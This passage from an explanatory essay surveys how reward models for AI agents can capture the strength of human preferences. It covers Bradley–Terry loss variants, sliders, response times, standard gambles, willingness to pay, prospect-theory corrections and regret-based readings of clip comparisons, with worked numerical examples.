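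The annotators' choices mostly agreed with their scores. The correlation between strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90, though the annotators had just scored both answers when they chose and may have wanted to be consistent. They still preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so choices can reveal differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

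Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data by averaging the three most similar labels for each pair. They dropped the pair if even those three were far apart, or if the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise is automatic, because they removed the pairs on which people disagreed. Removing those pairs also makes it harder to tell small gaps from large ones with the Bradley–Terry model, which relies on disagreement to do so.

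The strength labels can make up for some of this loss. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the loss, where d is the gap between the chosen and rejected answers and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- Regular: −ln σ(d)
- Margin: −ln σ(d − m)
- Scaled: −m ln σ(d)

The regular loss doesn't use the label for how strong the preference is. The margin loss pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is strong. The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair as if it occurred three times. For a score gap of 2 and a "much better" label, the regular loss is 0.13, the margin loss is 1.31 and the scaled loss is 0.38.

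Each version started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and was compared with a model that predicts helpfulness scores by squared-error regression. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, regular loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 |
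| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter much whether developers collect scores or choices, as long as the training uses the strength of the preference. They got their best result by using both. They first trained a model to predict helpfulness scores, then trained it further on choices with the scaled loss. Finally, they extrapolated by moving the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had changed them.

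RewardBench only checks which answer scores higher, so these results don't show whether the gaps are the right size. Suppose raters label the typo correction "slightly better" and the dose correction "much better", and the 1% who choose the wrong version use the same labels. With the margin loss, the best-fitting gaps are about 5.6 and 7.6, so the dose error counts as only a third worse than the typo. With the scaled loss, both gaps are still 4.6, because the label scales the loss equally for the 99 right choices and the one wrong choice. Training usually stops before it reaches the best fit, so the dose error may still end up with a somewhat larger gap. But the scaled loss mainly helps when preferences conflict. If short answers win half the pairs by "much better" and long answers win the other half by "slightly better", the regular loss gives a gap of zero and the scaled loss gives short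 answers a lead of ln 3.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression on scores beat Bradley–Terry training by a large margin across a range of language models, although the margin was much smaller for stronger models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Bradley–Terry models seem to have learned from choices without strength labels. If so, the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training on choices works less well when it ignores their strength.

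The two kinds of model also differ in how developers can use their scores. Wang and colleagues' regression model usually gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same request.

### Sliders

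A slider lets raters express strength more finely than three labels do. In Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, a user watches two robot trajectories and moves a slider towards the one she prefers, further if she prefers it more. The position runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The learning algorithm assumes that, apart from random error,

slider position = [r(P) − r(Q)] / β

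where r(P) and r(Q) are the returns of the two trajectories and β is the gap at which she pushes the slider all the way. The algorithm estimates β along with her preferences.

In a driving simulation with 284 artificial users, sliders led to better estimates of the users' preferences than a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot had to serve a drink. Participants might care about, for example, which drink it brought, how fast it moved and whether it reached over a pan on the stove. They answered ten questions in each format. The algorithm then showed them the trajectory it predicted they would like best, and they rated how well it fitted their preferences.

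In both studies, the slider gave the algorithm more information, so the preferences it learned were better at predicting ten further answers. Those answers were also slider positions, though, which may have favoured the slider. Users' ratings of the final trajectories didn't differ significantly between the formats, so there is no clear evidence that the slider gave them a better robot. They also found the slider harder to use and no more expressive.

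A slider also has a fixed range, like a scale from 0 to 10, so it can't record both a typo and a dose error that matters a thousand times as much.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a developer could also estimate strength from the time they take. This costs the rater no extra effort. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses a model from psychology, the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold on one side. The larger the utility gap d, the faster the evidence drifts towards the better option. If the threshold is a, then

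P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d) · tanh(ad)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the two formulas together give

d/a = average choice / average decision time

With a threshold of 1, a gap of 2.3 gives a choice rate of 99% and an average decision time of 0.43. Doubling the gap raises the choice rate to 99.99%, a difference that a developer would need thousands of comparisons to see, but it cuts the average decision time by about half, to 0.22.

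The paper fitted this model to people's choices and response times in three existing datasets, then simulated a system that had to find each person's favourite option. The system made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. The simulations rest on the fitted model, so they show how much response times could help if people decide roughly as the model assumes. According to the paper, crowdworkers' attention can vary, which makes their response times less reliable. Long agent runs add another problem, because people spend most of the response time reading them.

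Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four judgements for each pair. Their method ranks comparisons by some sign of how strong the preference was, and trains the reward model so that the differences between its scores for the two answers follow the same order. It ranks response times separately for each worker, because some workers are faster than others. Response times didn't help, possibly because they included the time workers spent filling in labels and reasons. Using labels of "slight" or "clear" preference instead improved accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Using agreement among the four workers improved it by 3 points.

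With many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model would also measure strength of preference by how often workers agree, so it can't separate the typo from the dose error either. If all four workers prefer the correction in both cases, the two preferences count as equally strong. Response times could even put them in the wrong order, since a typo is visible at a glance and a wrong dose may take a minute to check.

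## Trade-off questions: lotteries, money and time

Suppose a chatbot makes the dose error from the previous section in answering one request and the typo in answering another, and its developer can train away only one of them. Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choices between answers to the same request can't show which one to remove, no matter how many choices the developer collects.

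The proof needs only two people and two models. Model A gives the right dose but leaves the typo, and model B corrects the typo but gives the wrong dose. Anna and Ben both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the clean text to the typo. Anna cares more about the dose, so she prefers model A overall, while Ben cares more about the typo and prefers model B. If a developer asks them about one request at a time, they make the same choices. Any training method will therefore produce the same model for both, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. If their choices wavered, the choice rates that the Bradley–Terry model uses would provide a little more information, but those rates are a poor guide to importance.

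Training does force such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to people's choices without first training a separate reward model. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs of answers. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss.

The problem comes from the questions, not from ordinal data as the paper's title suggests. A developer could solve it by asking Anna and Ben each to choose between the two whole models. Choices between lotteries would also work. If Anna finds a 1-in-1,000 chance of correcting the dose as good as correcting the typo for certain, then correcting the dose matters 1,000 times as much to her as correcting the typo. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives cardinal utilities from choices of this kind.

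Whitfill and Slocum also show that if a person's preferences between models satisfy the four axioms, a model's utility is the sum of the utilities of its answers to all the requests. Each request can have its own zero, but they must all share one unit, and choices between answers to a single request don't fix that unit. Comparing whole models would fix it, but Whitfill and Slocum think it might take someone weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. Economists and doctors ask smaller questions about how much certainty, time or money a person would give up for an improvement.

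### Three questions from medicine and economics

Health economists use the standard gamble to put a number on an illness. A person chooses between staying ill for certain and accepting a treatment that gives her full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. If she has no preference at p = 0.8, her illness has a utility of 0.8 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, as *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* explains. People find it hard to name such a probability outright. In *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, a computer program varied the chances back and forth until the person had no preference. It showed the risk of death by blacking out faces in a grid of 100.

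For the Lisbon trip, a developer could similarly ask the rater what risk of leaking the company's customer records she would accept for a chance to replace the wrong hotel with a flawless booking. If she considers the leak a thousand times worse than the wrong hotel, her answer should be 0.1%, as in the section on direct scores. A gamble has no lowest score, so it can record a disaster that doesn't fit on a scale from 0 to 10.

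But it requires very fine answers. With the leak at 0 and the flawless trip at 1, the wrong hotel has a utility of 0.999. The program with the faces changed risks in steps of 1%, so it couldn't have distinguished the wrong hotel from the flawless trip. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* has the same problem with death as the worst outcome, because the other utilities of very risk-averse people can be so close to 1 that rounding makes them look equal. The study therefore sets the two worst states to 0 and 1 while fitting the data, and rescales afterwards. This solves the rounding problem, but it doesn't help if a rater has no sense of the difference between a risk of 0.1% and 0.01%.

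The certainty-equivalent method instead keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure outcome (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996, *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*). Suppose an agent has an equal chance of saving the rater $400 on a flight or saving her nothing, and she values this gamble the same as a certain saving of $150. With u($0) = 0 and u($400) = 1, a saving of $150 has a utility of 0.5. The interviewer can then offer an equal chance of $150 or nothing. If she values that the same as a certain $60, then $60 has a utility of 0.25. Answering in dollars may be easier than naming a probability, but the method only works for outcomes that can vary in small steps.

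A time trade-off involves no uncertainty. If someone finds ten years with frequent headaches as good as seven healthy years, life with headaches has a utility of 7/10 = 0.7. A developer could ask a user whether she would rather have ten hours' work from an agent that keeps interrupting her or seven hours' work from one that doesn't. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* describes time trade-offs as simpler to administer than gambles, because people have difficulty with probabilities. But the calculation assumes that the value of a state doesn't depend on how long it lasts, and a user who can tolerate interruptions for an hour may find them maddening after ten.

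### How many crashes a reward function allows

The standard gamble also works in reverse. If someone has already written down utilities, we can calculate which gambles they imply and ask whether anyone would accept them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for self-driving cars. They considered three trajectories: the car reaches its destination, it crashes halfway there, or it stays parked. Let p be the probability of success at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. If G is the return of a trajectory, then

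G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

For example, a designer might give a crash −10, staying parked 0 and a successful trip 100. These numbers look reasonable, since the crash is clearly bad and the trip clearly good. But they give

0 = 100p − 10(1 − p)

so p = 1/11, and driving is worthwhile even if ten out of eleven trips end in a crash. To make this easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

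km per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. With trips of 10 km, the result is (0.1 + 0.5) × 10 = 6 km. An agent trained on these numbers would get a higher return by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashed less than once every 6 km.

Suppose people will tolerate one crash per 500,000 km. That is about 50,000 successful trips per crash, so the crash has to cancel out 50,000 rewards of 100, which makes its score about −5 million. Few people would give that number if asked to score a crash, although they might give a sensible answer if asked what crash rate they would tolerate.

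Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could calculate these returns for nine of them. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway had a higher return than staying parked. The other two put these outcomes in the right order but allowed far too much risk. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where road safety standards don't apply.

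Researchers designed these reward functions, so the results don't measure how well raters judge risk. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers how they had chosen their numbers. All eight groups that explained their process had started with a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Nobody seems to have checked what the weights implied about crashes.

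A realistic crash penalty can stop the car from learning to drive. The car crashes constantly early in training, so with a penalty of 5 million it would soon learn not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they think the training method should solve it. The penalty can start small and grow as the car improves, as long as it eventually reaches its true value.

Knox and colleagues also use a gamble to examine rewards for progress. Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers. One taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway. Another completes half of its trips and cancels the other half before they start. Both earn half the possible reward on average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes, so getting halfway must be worth less than half as much to them as arriving.

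Knox and colleagues propose combining crashes, delays and comfort in one number by expressing them all in money. Governments already do this for risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for one person worth $11.60. For outcomes without a price, Knox and colleagues suggest asking people what they would pay.

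### Paying for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for better chatbot answers. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements on conversations from an earlier Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. For each judgement, a labeller saw a request with two answers, picked the better one and entered the most she would pay to get it instead of the other. The instructions explained that at any higher price she should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse answer. Labellers reported that picking an answer and entering a price took 6–10% longer than picking alone.

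The training method is a regression on differences. If w is the payment for replacing answer y with answer y′, the reward model minimises

[r(y′) − r(y) − w]²

A correction worth $100 should therefore produce a gap a thousand times as large as a correction worth $0.10 does. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough accurate payments, this method always finds the model the person likes best. The proof assumes that each dollar is worth the same to her, however many she has already spent. This is plausible for small sums, but the most she could pay to prevent a leak of customer records depends on her wealth.

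Five undergraduates and freelancers did the labelling for about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreement. Each training pair had only one labeller. On a small set that several people judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. If that figure measures agreement on which answer was better, random guessing would give 50%. Whitfill and Slocum also included some labels that are relative scores rather than payments. For these, labellers gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and scored other improvements against it.

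As a sanity check, the paper prints one pair of answers with a high payment and one with a low payment. In the high-payment pair, someone asked for common data structures. The better answer lists some, and the worse one is "#NAME?", the error a spreadsheet shows when it can't interpret a formula. The original answer was probably corrupted during data handling. The labeller was right to pay a lot to replace it, but almost any rating method would have detected this difference.

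### Do payments lead to better models?

The best test in the paper uses pairs of models that differ on only three requests, so that a person can compare the models overall. For each request, labellers chose between the two models' answers and stated a payment. They then said which model they preferred overall. Suppose model A's answer to one request is worth $10 more than model B's, and model B's answers to the other two are worth $1 more each. Model B wins two of the three choices, but the payments favour model A by $8.

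Whitfill and Slocum trained on each kind of data and checked which model came out ahead. Training on payments led to the labeller's preferred model, or an equally good one, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for choices. The two methods led to different models in 48 cases. Payments led to a preferred or equally good model in 44 of those and choices in 16, so the labeller must have been indifferent between the two models in about 12.

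This is evidence for payments because the labellers' overall preferences are a separate judgement, although labellers may have remembered their payments and added them up when they compared the whole models. I also expect the difference to be smaller in a repeat of the experiment, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

The results are much weaker in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on the choices in CardinalPrefs and another on the payments, then tested both on pairs not used in training.

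| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the pair as the labeller did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

In the first row, neither model did much better than a coin toss. Weighting by payment puts the second model about four points ahead, but a model trained on payments should be better at predicting them, even if payments are a poor measure of what people care about. The importance weights are more independent because they came from another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with those weights both models did worse than guessing.

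The results also depend heavily on a setting that controls how far training can move the language model from its starting point. At the three values Whitfill and Slocum tried, the payment model agreed with the labellers on 34%, 51.6% and 65% of pairs. A half-point difference means little compared with that variation. The payment model won more often on Arena-Hard, an outside test, but the paper gives no margin of error for that result.

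Whitfill and Slocum also report that the payment model predicted payments with 56% less squared error than the choice model. Noise alone could produce a large gap, contrary to their argument that the two models would then have had similar errors. Suppose payments are +1 or −1 at random, where the sign shows which answer the labeller preferred, and the choice model also predicts +1 or −1 at random. Its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is 2. A model trained by regression on the same payments would learn to predict 0 every time, and its average squared error would be 1, which is half as large even though neither model has learned anything about which answers labellers prefer.

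In a further experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers and supplied the exact size of each gap. Training on these sizes produced answers with a 50% higher average reward than training on choices alone. This suggests that accurate sizes would be very useful, so the main question is whether people can supply them.

### Stated money and real money

Nobody in the CardinalPrefs study paid anything. Economists have long known that people say they would pay more than they actually do, which they call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum defend their method by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which gathered 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35, well below the factor of two or three that many people had assumed. A later and larger analysis, *Factors Explaining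 the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. The factors it lists as affecting the bias include "cheap talk", in which the interviewer warns people about the bias before they answer, and corrections for how certain people are of their answers.

Exaggeration matters only when it is uneven, because doubling every payment only changes the unit. Suppose a rater would really pay $100 to correct the dose and $1 to correct the typo, but says $135 and $10 because small sums are easy to promise. Correcting the dose then looks 13.5 times as important as correcting the typo, instead of 100 times. Murphy and colleagues found that the ratios of stated to actual payments were severely skewed, with some far above the median, so there is little reason to assume that everyone exaggerates everything equally.

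The way a question is asked can also change the answer. In *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017) used trade-offs between income, life years and quality of life to estimate what people would pay for better health. The three procedures they compared gave considerably different results, and the answers were so skewed that they looked plausible only after the researchers removed the highest and lowest 5%. Removing extreme answers is awkward when training a reward model, because a rater who enters an enormous sum may have made a mistake or may be the only one who noticed the wrong dose.

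Another well-known fault is insensitivity to scope, meaning that the amount people say they would pay hardly grows with the size of the benefit. In the classic example, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If raters treat data leaks the same way, they will offer about as much to prevent a leak of a hundred customer records as a leak of a hundred thousand. An agent trained on those payments would have almost no incentive to keep a leak small. Developers can check for this by showing different raters the same incident at different sizes.

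### Why gambles and time trade-offs disagree

Gambles and time trade-offs don't involve money, but they produce different numbers. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked 97 students to value three states of poor health by both methods. The students imagined falling ill at 50, with 20 years left to live. If they had followed expected utility and given every year equal weight, the two methods would have produced the same numbers.

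| State of health | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.492 |
| Middle | 0.706 | 0.605 | 0.456 | 0.442 |
| Worst | 0.518 | 0.390 | 0.319 | 0.279 |

The gamble gave higher values for all three. Lipman and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually make risky choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. This helps explain the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing compared with a gamble. Allais's example in the first section depends on the same tendency.

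Lipman and colleagues measured these distortions for each student. For the median student, losses counted twice as much as gains. If we ignore the distortion of probabilities and write λ for the weight of losses, the corrected utility from a standard gamble is

u = p / [p + λ(1 − p)]

A student who takes the gamble only when the chance of full health is at least 75% appears to give her illness a utility of 0.75. But if losses weigh twice as much as gains for her, she refuses worse odds partly because she fears losing the years she has. Her corrected utility is then 0.75/(0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6.

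Distorted probabilities matter most for rare disasters. Lipman and colleagues also fitted a standard curve to the students' answers. For losses, the median curve was

w(p) = p^0.84 / [p^0.84 + (1 − p)^0.84]^(1/0.84)

where w(p) is the weight a person gives to a probability p. On this curve, a 1% risk gets a weight of about 2%, and a 0.1% risk gets about 0.3%. Consider again the rater who thinks a leak is a thousand times worse than the wrong hotel. She should accept a risk of 0.1%, but she will refuse any risk whose weight is more than 0.1%, and the curve reaches that weight at a risk of about 0.027%. A developer who took her answer at face value would conclude that the leak was about 3,700 times worse. The students only judged probabilities between 10% and 90%, so nobody knows whether the curve holds for such small risks. The example shows how much a slight bend in the curve could matter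 if it does.

Time trade-offs avoid probabilities but depend on how people value later years. Suppose each year counts 5% less than the one before. Seven healthy years are then worth 75% as much as ten, so the headaches have a utility of 0.75, and the uncorrected figure of 0.7 is too low. Reluctance to lose years pushes the uncorrected figure up, because people give up fewer years. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) measured both effects in 150 members of the public and used them to correct the results.

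In the student experiment, the two methods no longer differed significantly after the corrections. But when Lipman and colleagues used fitted curves instead of each student's measured answers, the gap remained, with the gamble giving 0.598 and the time trade-off 0.496 for the mildest state. The corrections also depend on the assumption that the students took the illness as their reference point. And 29 of the 97 students valued at least one state below a worse one, so some may not have had settled preferences.

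Even if the two methods agree, both could be wrong. The official Dutch value for the mildest state is 0.876. The students' uncorrected time trade-offs gave 0.665, and the correction lowered this to 0.492, further from the official value. Young, healthy students may feel differently about illness than the Dutch public does. Without an independent measure of what the state is worth to them, we can't tell how much of the difference is error.

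### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method cancels out the distortion of probabilities without measuring it. The rater compares two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome. Suppose two agents can each save her some work, and the amount depends on whether a supplier's website is running that day. She doesn't know how likely that is.

| | Website running | Website down |
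|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 hours saved | 5 hours saved |
| Agent B | ? | 2 hours saved |

The rater fills in the number that makes the agents equally good. Say she answers 16 hours. The interviewer then changes agent A's 10 hours to 16 and asks again, and this time she answers 24. If the website is running with probability q, her two answers mean that

q[u(16) − u(10)] = (1 − q)[u(5) − u(2)]

q[u(24) − u(16)] = (1 − q)[u(5) − u(2)]

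The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and q cancels out. Going from 16 to 24 hours is therefore worth as much to her as going from 10 to 16. We can set u(10) = 0, u(16) = 1 and u(24) = 2, and continue for as many steps as we need. It doesn't matter what q is, or whether she exaggerates it, as long as she gives it the same weight in both questions. Wakker and Deneffe show that the method still works under prospect theory if all the outcomes are gains (or all are losses) and the website being up is always the better case.

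Wakker and Deneffe tested the method with choices between two operations, whose results depended on which of two diseases the patient had. Starting from 6 years of life, people's average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so the 8.4 years from 23.1 to 31.5 added as much utility as the 5.3 years from 6 to 11.3. They then put the same outcomes into standard gambles. If someone is consistent with expected utility, their first three answers should be as good as gambles with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of living as long as their fourth answer, and otherwise only 6 years. They also ran a similar experiment about investments.

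| Sure outcome | Consistent answer | Years of life | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| Second step | 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| Third step | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

People demanded much better odds than their trade-off answers implied, especially when the gamble was over years of life. Taken literally, their answers to the gamble would give the first step more than twice the utility it has under the trade-off method. Wakker and Deneffe attribute this partly to the certainty effect and partly to having people name a probability, which may make them pay more attention to probabilities and so dislike the risk more. These averages come from only 20 people for years of life and 35 for money, and the comparison assumes that the trade-off answers are right.

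The trade-off method is also harder for people than a standard gamble. They have to compare two gambles, and each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake can affect every later answer. Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude 13 of the 54 people in the life-years experiment. Most had misunderstood or skipped questions, and for four, no lifespan was long enough to make the last two gambles equally attractive. Wakker and Deneffe suggest repeating the series with different reference outcomes and asking people to resolve any contradictions. A company could do this with a few of its own safety staff, but it would hardly be practical with thousands of crowdworkers.

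For AI agents, the largest obstacle is that trade-off questions need outcomes that vary in small steps. Hours and dollars do, but there is no obvious series of steps between booking the wrong hotel and leaking customer records. The number of leaked records could provide such steps, but only if raters' answers depend on that number more than people's payments depended on the number of birds.

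## What people are scoring when actions come in sequence

A rater can say what she would pay for a better trip to Lisbon because a trip is a definite outcome. Developers often ask her to judge only part of an action sequence, such as a single step or a clip of a few seconds, and her answer could then mean several things. She may judge only what happens in the clip, or also where it leaves the agent. She may compare the agent's choices with what it usually does, or with the best it could have done. An algorithm that learns from her answers has to assume one of these interpretations, and if it assumes the wrong one, the agent can learn behaviour she did not want.

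### Four readings of a clip

Suppose a clip contains n steps. The agent starts in state s₀, ends in sₙ and earns rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁, which stand for what the rater cares about and which the algorithm can't see. V(s) and Q(s, a) are again the expected returns when the agent behaves as usual. V*(s) and Q*(s, a) are the expected returns when it behaves as well as possible from then on. With no discount, the four readings are:

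- Reward collected, or partial return: r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁
- Change in expected return: (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁) + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)
- Advantage over usual behaviour: the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the steps
- Regret: the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps

The change in expected return adds the value of the clip's end state and subtracts the value of its start state. Regret measures how much worse the agent's actions were than the best ones available, so a clip of perfect decisions has zero regret.

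A hypothetical robot starts in a long corridor, four steps from its charger. It loses one point per step and the task ends at the charger, so V* is minus the distance to the charger. In clip A, the robot takes three steps towards the charger and ends up one step from it. In clip B, it takes three steps the other way and ends up seven steps from it. The robot's usual policy is to step towards the charger 75% of the time and away from it 25% of the time. Under that policy it needs two steps on average to get one step closer, so V is minus twice the distance. A step towards the charger loses one point and raises V by 2, so its advantage is +1. A step away loses one point and lowers V by 2, so its advantage is −3.

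| Reading | Clip A (ends beside the charger) | Clip B (ends far away) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −3 | −3 |
| Change in expected return | −3 − 1 + 4 = 0 | −3 − 7 + 4 = −6 |
| Advantage over usual behaviour | +3 | −9 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

Most methods that learn from choices between clips put the reward each clip collects into the Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did. Both clips here collect the same reward, so the formula predicts that raters will choose clip A 50% of the time. If regret is used instead, the gap is 6 and the prediction is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%, which is more realistic because almost anyone would choose clip A.

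The example extends one with two-step clips from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). The paper also describes a car that is speeding towards a brick wall when its clip ends, and another that avoids an imminent crash but scrapes the wall. The first car has collected more reward, because only the second has lost points for touching the wall.

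Regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed when every action has a certain result, but the two differ when luck plays a part. When the Lisbon agent bought its ticket without checking the dates, the expected return fell from 8 to 5, but the dates turned out to match. If 8 and 5 were also the highest expected returns any agent could have had before and after the purchase, the purchase has a regret of 3. But if the clip runs until the booking is complete and worth 10, the expected return rises by 2 over the clip, from 8 to 10. A rater will mark this clip down if they care about decisions but up if they care about results.

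### How people reward a learner

People also use rewards in ways that none of these formulas cover. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf is no progress towards a cake, so they were presumably trying to get the robot to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had used last.

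The learning algorithm couldn't interpret a reward for something that hadn't happened yet. If the robot had just put down the flour, a reward meant to make it pick up the bowl made it more likely to put down the flour. All but one participant still taught the robot the task, so misread rewards don't always prevent a robot from learning a simple task. But many people stopped clicking on objects during training, and said in interviews that clicking didn't seem to work.

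*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes a test of whether people judge an action against the learner's usual behaviour. Crowdworkers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step they moved a slider that ran from punishments such as scolding to rewards such as treats. The researchers coded its positions from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds, some people saw a dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw one that avoided them but took a detour, and others saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

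| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average score for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 |
| Detour | −18.3 |
| Best route | −10.8 |

The step and its regret were the same each time, but people praised the step in a dog that had been bad and criticised it in the others. Advantage over usual behaviour explains the praise after a bad start and the criticism after a good one, but not the middle row. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet it got the lowest average score. Perhaps people were annoyed that it hadn't improved. The difference between the last two rows wasn't significant, so we can conclude only that people judged the dog partly by its past and partly by what they wanted it to do.

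The learning algorithm that *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduces, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats people's scores as advantages. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has one part that chooses actions (the actor) and another that estimates how much better or worse each action went than expected (the critic). COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the person's score f. After action a in state s, it changes the actor's settings θ by

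Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the settings to raise that probability, and α controls the size of the change. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and the settings stay the same when there is no score. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting more scores. If the scores are advantages, the settings converge to a point where no small change would improve the agent's expected return.

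Under this reading, praise for an action should fade as the agent learns it. In the corridor, a step towards the charger has an advantage of 1 when the robot steps that way 75% of the time, 0.25 when it does so 90% of the time, and 0 once it always does. A robot trained with COACH keeps taking the action after the praise stops. But TAMER, the method used to train Nexi, fits a stable score to each action, so it treats fading praise as evidence that the action has become worse, and the robot can unlearn it.

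It is less clear whether people's praise fades. Some earlier studies found that it did, although the trainers may just have been tired. Thomaz and colleagues instead found that the number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training. They think people were encouraged by seeing that their rewards were working.

### Which reading fits people's choices

When people choose between clips, the best evidence suggests that regret explains their choices better than the reward collected does. Knox and colleagues had crowdworkers compare clips from a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to make a delivery. The vehicle earns 50 points at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and gains or loses a point or two for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than collected reward did, and reward functions learned by assuming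 that people choose by regret led to better play.

But the result of every move in this game was certain, so the experiment can't show whether people were judging the vehicle's decisions or where it ended up. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it. That is plausible in a small grid with simple rules, but less so in long agent runs, where even Shen and colleagues' software engineer marked several steps that had done no harm.

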